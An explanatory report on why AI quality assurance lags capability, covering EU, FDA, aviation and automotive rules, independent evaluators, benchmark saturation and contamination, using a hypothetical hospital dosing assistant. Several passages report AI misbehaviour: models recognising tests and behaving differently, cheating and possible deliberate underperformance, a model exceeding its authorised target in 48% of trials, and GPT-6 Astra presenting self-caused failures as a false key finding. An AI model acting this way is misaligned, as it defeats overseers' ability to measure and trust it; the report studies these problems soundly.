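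The amending law also narrows the meaning of a safety component, which no longer includes software intended solely to assist users or improve efficiency. A supplier might try to use this exemption for the hospital's assistant, but it wouldn't help if the assistant is itself a medical device. Where medical device law already gives equal protection, the Commission may limit some of the Act's duties to avoid duplicate work. The Commission has yet to issue its guidelines on combining risk management under the two sets of rules (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

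A European hospital that wants to deploy the assistant in 2027 can't wait for these documents, but it can set its own thresholds and keep the evidence. Articles 9 and 15 will require both, whatever the standards contain.

### What three sectors allow

The AI Act's high-risk articles do not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, which remain under their own safety laws. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. The evidence a regulator would accept for a language model therefore depends on the sector.

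**Medical devices in the United States.** A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. UpDoc's announcement seems to contradict this. The most likely explanation is that the FDA regards the fixed dose calculation as the device, since the FDA's summary never mentions a language model.

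In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It starts from the problem that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" (quoted in Digital Health Insights) may not suit these devices. The FDA suggests a competency assessment, loosely modelled on the training of doctors, in which a product would pass benchmark tests and then be confirmed in clinical conditions. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the assessment would apply to the finished product, not the underlying model. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if monitoring afterwards is closer. On the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not even draft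 guidance.

Some products are getting closer to regulatory approval. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from November, concerns software that drafts radiology reports. The designation gives a company faster contact with reviewers, but not permission to sell the product.

Other software never reaches the FDA. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on which tools for supporting clinicians' decisions don't count as devices, and Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that this may allow wider use of language models. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, criticizes the August paper for not settling which generative functions count as devices. An American hospital could therefore legally use a language model that no regulator has examined,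 and the only assurance case would be the hospital's own.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach to machine learning in a concept paper in 2024 and proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, if the systems were trained with supervised or unsupervised learning and frozen before approval. It leaves reinforcement learning for later, which excludes most commercial language models because their developers use that method in the final stages of training. In the paper, EASA also asks developers to show that their training data cover the conditions in which the system will operate, which a company can't do if it buys access to someone else's model.

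There is therefore no accepted way to approve a language model for a function that could endanger an aircraft. An airline could still let mechanics use one to search maintenance manuals, as long as they then work from the approved page rather than the model's summary.

**Road vehicles.** ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. It doesn't forbid any type of model, but the carmaker must analyse how errors in the AI could cause harm, justify its data, and produce an assurance argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A language model that operates the radio or answers questions about the car is easy to justify if it has no access to the brakes. Chinese carmakers such as Li Auto already sell driver assistance built on models that combine vision, language and control, but the driver must watch the road and is responsible for the car. To justify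 letting such a model drive unsupervised, a carmaker would need either safeguards that don't rely on the model or evidence about very rare failures.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is more restrictive. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI by how well existing safety methods can deal with it and by how close it is to the safety function. A large language model would probably fall into the class for which nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. According to the report, AI creates little difficulty when it has no part in the safety function and engineers have separated it well enough that it can't interfere with that function. The report gives only guidance, and a later specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

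| Sector | What a language model could do today | What has no precedent or accepted method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (US) | Talk to patients around a fixed dose calculation; support clinicians outside the device rules | Choose a patient's dose by itself |
| Aviation (Europe) | Search manuals on the ground | Perform a function that could endanger an aircraft |
| Road vehicles | Act as a voice assistant; help a driver who is watching the road | Drive without supervision and without independent safeguards |
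| Industrial control | Explain alarms to operators, with no connection to the safety system | Decide when to shut down a plant |

The hospital's assistant, with a pharmacist approving every order, resembles the middle column. Without the pharmacist it would belong in the last one.

### Who checks

The developer of a system knows the most about it but also has the strongest reason to approve it. The AI Act still relies heavily on the provider's own tests, though an outside body reviews the evidence for many medical devices. The organisation that uses the system must also follow the instructions, assign human oversight to competent staff, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A hospital that builds its own assistant on a general-purpose model and puts it into service under its own name is also the provider, so it can't leave compliance with Articles 9 and 15 to the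 company that sold it the model.

Independent assessors are supposed to make up for the developer's bias, but they depend on the developer for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

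METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR, using its access, disagreed with the company about whether the models had crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. METR thought it plausible that they already had, which a reader would not have learnt from Anthropic's own report.

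Anthropic may redact non-public information from METR's reports, and METR may disclose that Anthropic did so. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to trust its judgement because they can't check its reasoning against the evidence, which is awkward if trustworthiness has to be verifiable.

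OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two months later, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to wait. The arrangements for two of them show how narrow the work is:

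| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors? | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception? |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Six staff inside OpenAI, under agreed limits | Staff on site, reviewing internal tests |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This term of the agreement is particularly valuable because, if assessors can't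 publish everything they saw, readers at least need to know what the assessors weren't allowed to see.

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them. But an Illinois law will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

None of this work covers the hospital's assistant. METR and Apollo Research study dangers such as models that evade control, and the Illinois audits will examine the companies that develop models. An assessor could find no problems at the developer even if the hospital's drug list were a year out of date. The FDA's discussion paper offers a possible remedy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether qualified outsiders could maintain test sets, run parts of a competency assessment,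 or judge the answers.

Until such a service exists, the hospital can hire its own assessors, perhaps a pharmacist and a safety engineer from another hospital. The contract should give them the complete system, the logs and the raw test results, and pay them the same whatever they conclude. They should report to the hospital's board, not to the manager who bought the assistant, and list anything they asked for and didn't get. Their time is best spent on the weakest part of the evidence. They could write the planted errors themselves, without telling the pharmacists or the supplier what kinds to expect, and check whether the pharmacists still catch 90% of them.

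## Why quality assurance falls behind capability

Developers quickly find out what a new model can do, but collecting evidence about how often and how badly it fails takes much longer. The hypothetical hospital's assessors could spend months replaying old orders and planting errors, and the supplier might be selling a different model by the time they finished.

This lag is hard to express as a difference between two speeds. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Evidence about failures has no agreed unit either, so nobody can calculate how much faster capability grows than that evidence does.

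For a given task and failure limit, it is easier to compare two dates: the day a model could first do the task and the day somebody had enough evidence that it stayed within the limit. Quality assurance has fallen behind if the time between them is longer than the model stays in use. The hospital would need 15 months to collect 46,000 drafts from real use. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. By 18 November it had also launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). At one model every two months, about seven more would appear before the hospital had finished testing the first.

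Quality assurance falls behind capability partly because it requires more evidence. One good draft is enough to show that a model can write an order, but it takes tens of thousands of drafts to show that the model rarely writes a dangerous one.

### The evaluation gap

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Tests often seem to overstate usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. The report also found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, and that current techniques could not bring failure rates down to the level that many high-stakes uses require. Its evidence was published before December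 2025, so the models it discusses are out of date, but newer models show the same gap.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured the gap on its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standard it expects of an employee, where 100% means it could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65% each.

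In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up would have had no reason to suspect that this finding was false.

In November, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but when graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on the index than its predecessor, but its grade was no higher than the predecessor's in October. If Epoch kept the same tasks and grading, the model's benchmark gains did not improve its performance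 on this work.

Epoch's study is small, all of its tasks come from one organisation, and its graders were judging whether software could replace them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts the two models in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. Epoch's result is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general, but much stronger evidence that a buyer can't use an index score to predict how well a model will do a particular job.

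### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer shows which is better. This can happen within about a year. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on a revised version of the test, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

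Saturation is a bigger problem for people who rank models than for people who approve them. By the rule of three, a model with full marks on 200 questions could still fail 1.5% of the time, so a test of this length could never establish a lower failure rate. Testers can also write harder questions. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark on which the top score was 12%. But harder tests take more work to build. *GDPx* needed 14 specialist companies to help write its tasks. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less (*Progress Report*, 2026), so METR had to build longer ones as models improved.

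Tests also lose their value when the questions leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. Questions leak because developers train models on text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and answers. Suppose the invented hospital publishes its test questions and the supplier's next model sees half of them in training. If the model gets all of those right and fails on 0.3% of the others, its measured failure rate will be 0.15%. It will meet the hospital's 0.2% limit in the test but exceed it on the ward. Developers can cause the same problem without a leak because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they sometimes train a model for a benchmark, much as a school teaches to an exam.

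Keeping a benchmark's questions private prevents leaks, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. Epoch reviews other groups' benchmarks. Of the eight reviews that Mantell and Stewart report, Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

A sound test can still produce two very different scores for one model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the organisation behind the benchmark recorded 62.7% with its standard software around the model and 99.9% with a provider-specific adapter. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. Both scores may be correct, but they describe different systems, and a hospital that ran the model in its own set-up would be using a third system.

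### A product without a fixed use

A flight computer does one job, and its makers know roughly what inputs it will receive. The developer of a general-purpose model can't write down such an operational profile, because hospitals, banks and schools will all use the model differently, some in ways nobody expected.

Testers cannot assume that a model that succeeds at hard tasks will also succeed at easy ones, because models' abilities are what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". Leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Average scores also hide unevenness between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's index in September and a record score for mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

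A developer can improve a model at hundreds of tasks with one round of training, but each task needs its own definition of failure and its own test. If a model is used for 50 tasks and each requires 3,000 failure-free answers, somebody has to judge 150,000 answers.

This problem is much worse for developers than for buyers. The invented hospital knows what its staff ask because it keeps logs, and it can keep the profile fairly steady by having the assistant refuse questions that the drug list doesn't cover. It then loses some of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

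### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Some models can also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

A larger sample doesn't correct the resulting error. Suppose that the invented assistant recognises 80% of test questions as tests. It takes more care with those and fails on 0.1% of them, but it fails on 0.5% of everything else. The hospital will measure a failure rate of

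0.80 × 0.001 + 0.20 × 0.005 = 0.0018,

or 0.18%, and approve an assistant that fails on 0.5% of real questions. Asking ten times as many test questions would only make the hospital more confident of the wrong figure.

This matters most for safety tests, which often put a model in an artificial situation with an obvious temptation. A nurse's question about amoxicillin looks the same in a test as on the ward, particularly if the testers replay real requests. The 50 malicious requests that the hospital wrote for its refusal test would be easier to recognise as a test. Audits of answers from daily use avoid the problem, since there is no test to recognise, but they find faulty answers only after staff have received them.

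Testers can also check the reasoning a model writes before answering for signs that it recognizes a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it revealed many cases of cheating. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The approach works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

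### How fast models are changing

If AI speeds up AI research, testers will have even less time with each model. The evidence on this is mixed. In November 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

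Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up of its own in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the October report. METR's estimate and Google DeepMind's could both be right, because they concern different companies and different measures. Both rest on internal data that outsiders can't examine.

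Testers fall behind whichever account is right, because even at a steady pace, a new model every two months is too fast for a 15-month test. Expert reviews also fall behind. On 5 November, METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models from July. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days later.

Smaller studies can keep up with model releases. Epoch published its grades for Fable 5.2 eight days after the release. But in late November, the Princeton reliability tracker, which requires running every task repeatedly, still had no models released after May.

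A buyer can also change models less often. If the invented hospital changed models once a year, and its contract required the supplier to keep the old one running, it would have time to test properly. But it would go without a year of improvements, including better resistance to prompt injection, so it would want an exception for urgent security fixes.

### Money, incentives and access

Better models make failures more expensive to study, because rarer failures take more tests to find.

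For many tasks, quality assurance could keep up in principle, but it costs too much. The hospital's safety test takes 1,500 hours of a pharmacist's time. Repeating it for six new models a year would take about 9,200 hours, or the full-time work of five pharmacists, and no hospital would pay for that. If 50 hospitals with similar orders and the same assistant shared the work, each would contribute less than four hours a week, but each would prefer to leave the work to the others.

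It is harder to show how much companies' incentives contribute. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have reasons to withhold important information, and that the pace of development can pressure them to put speed before risk management. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra opens by calling it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and moves straight to its benchmark scores. Still, the announcement uses the word "aligned" because customers care how a model behaves, and it includes a test of whether the model oversteps its authority. If buyers asked for failure rates before signing a contract, suppliers would have a stronger reason to measure them.

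Access clearly affects what outsiders can find out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Using some non-public material, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

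Even so, better access would close only part of the gap, because developers can be uncertain too. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said afterwards that it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. METR explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

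### What has improved

Some failures have become rarer. AAP reports that hallucinations are less common, and Rabanser and colleagues found clear gains in calibration and rule-following. OpenAI built a test after a hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra never did.

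Patients and other users benefit directly from such gains, but making a model safer doesn't in itself produce better evidence of its safety. OpenAI designed this test around a failure it already knew about, so Astra's result is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. And if the test had 100 cases, Astra could pass them all and still have a true failure rate of 3% on such cases.

AI now does part of the testing, which is the best reason to expect quality assurance to catch up with capability. Judge models grade answers, and OpenAI includes automated attackers in its tests. As models improve, they should become better testers too, but someone still has to check their work. If a judge model shares the assistant's misconception about a drug, it will approve the wrong dose every time, and only a pharmacist or an independent source can reveal the error.

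### Where a machine can check the result

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, so no referee could have read it. But it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic said its new model had built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*).

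People could accept the Riemann proof without knowing how often Claude makes mistakes in mathematics, because Lean checked it. If Claude had produced a hundred faulty proofs first, Lean would have rejected them all. With such a checker, a bad model wastes time but can't get a false theorem accepted. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, the same kind of validation that the hospital's methotrexate rule needed.

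Most work has no such checker. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is probably because developers can use an automatic checker to train a model as well as to test it. Epoch's results fit this pattern. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement. The only task Epoch dropped because a model could usually do it was making a basic chart, which a person can check at a glance.

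Models are therefore weaker at open-ended work, and testers are least able to tell how weak they are there. In the invented hospital, a program can check whether a dose exceeds the maximum in the drug list, but not whether a frail patient would be better off without the drug, a question on which two good doctors might disagree. An assistant could answer both questions equally fluently.

### Technical limits and choices

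One way to sort the causes is to ask what would be left of each if testers had plenty of money and full access:

| Cause | Mainly a matter of | What would reduce it | What would be left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated or leaked tests | Money | New private tests that outsiders may audit | Long tasks still take a long time to write and check |
| No fixed operational profile | Technology for developers, choice for buyers | Narrower uses | Uses that nobody foresaw |
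| Frequent new models | Incentives | Contracts that keep old versions running | Security fixes that can't wait |
| Cost of finding rare failures | Money | Shared testing; programs that check results | Open-ended tasks, where experts disagree about what a failure is |
| Recognition of tests | Technology | Replayed requests; audits of daily use | A model that behaves differently only in rare, serious cases |
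| Rewards for capability | Incentives | Buyers and laws that demand failure rates | Claims that are hard for anyone to check |
| Evaluators' lack of access | Access | Contracts or laws that grant it | Evidence that insiders can't interpret either |

For a narrow job such as quoting doses from a drug list, most of the delay in quality assurance comes from money, contracts and coordination. Hospitals could remove much of it with existing methods, by sharing tests, changing models less often and having programs check whatever they can.

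The technical limits matter most for open-ended advice and for models that can recognise a test. With more money, the hospital could gather more opinions on whether a frail patient should take a drug, but it would still have no established correct answer to compare the model's advice against. There is also no dependable way yet to show that a model that behaved well throughout a test would have done the same if it had ruled out being monitored.
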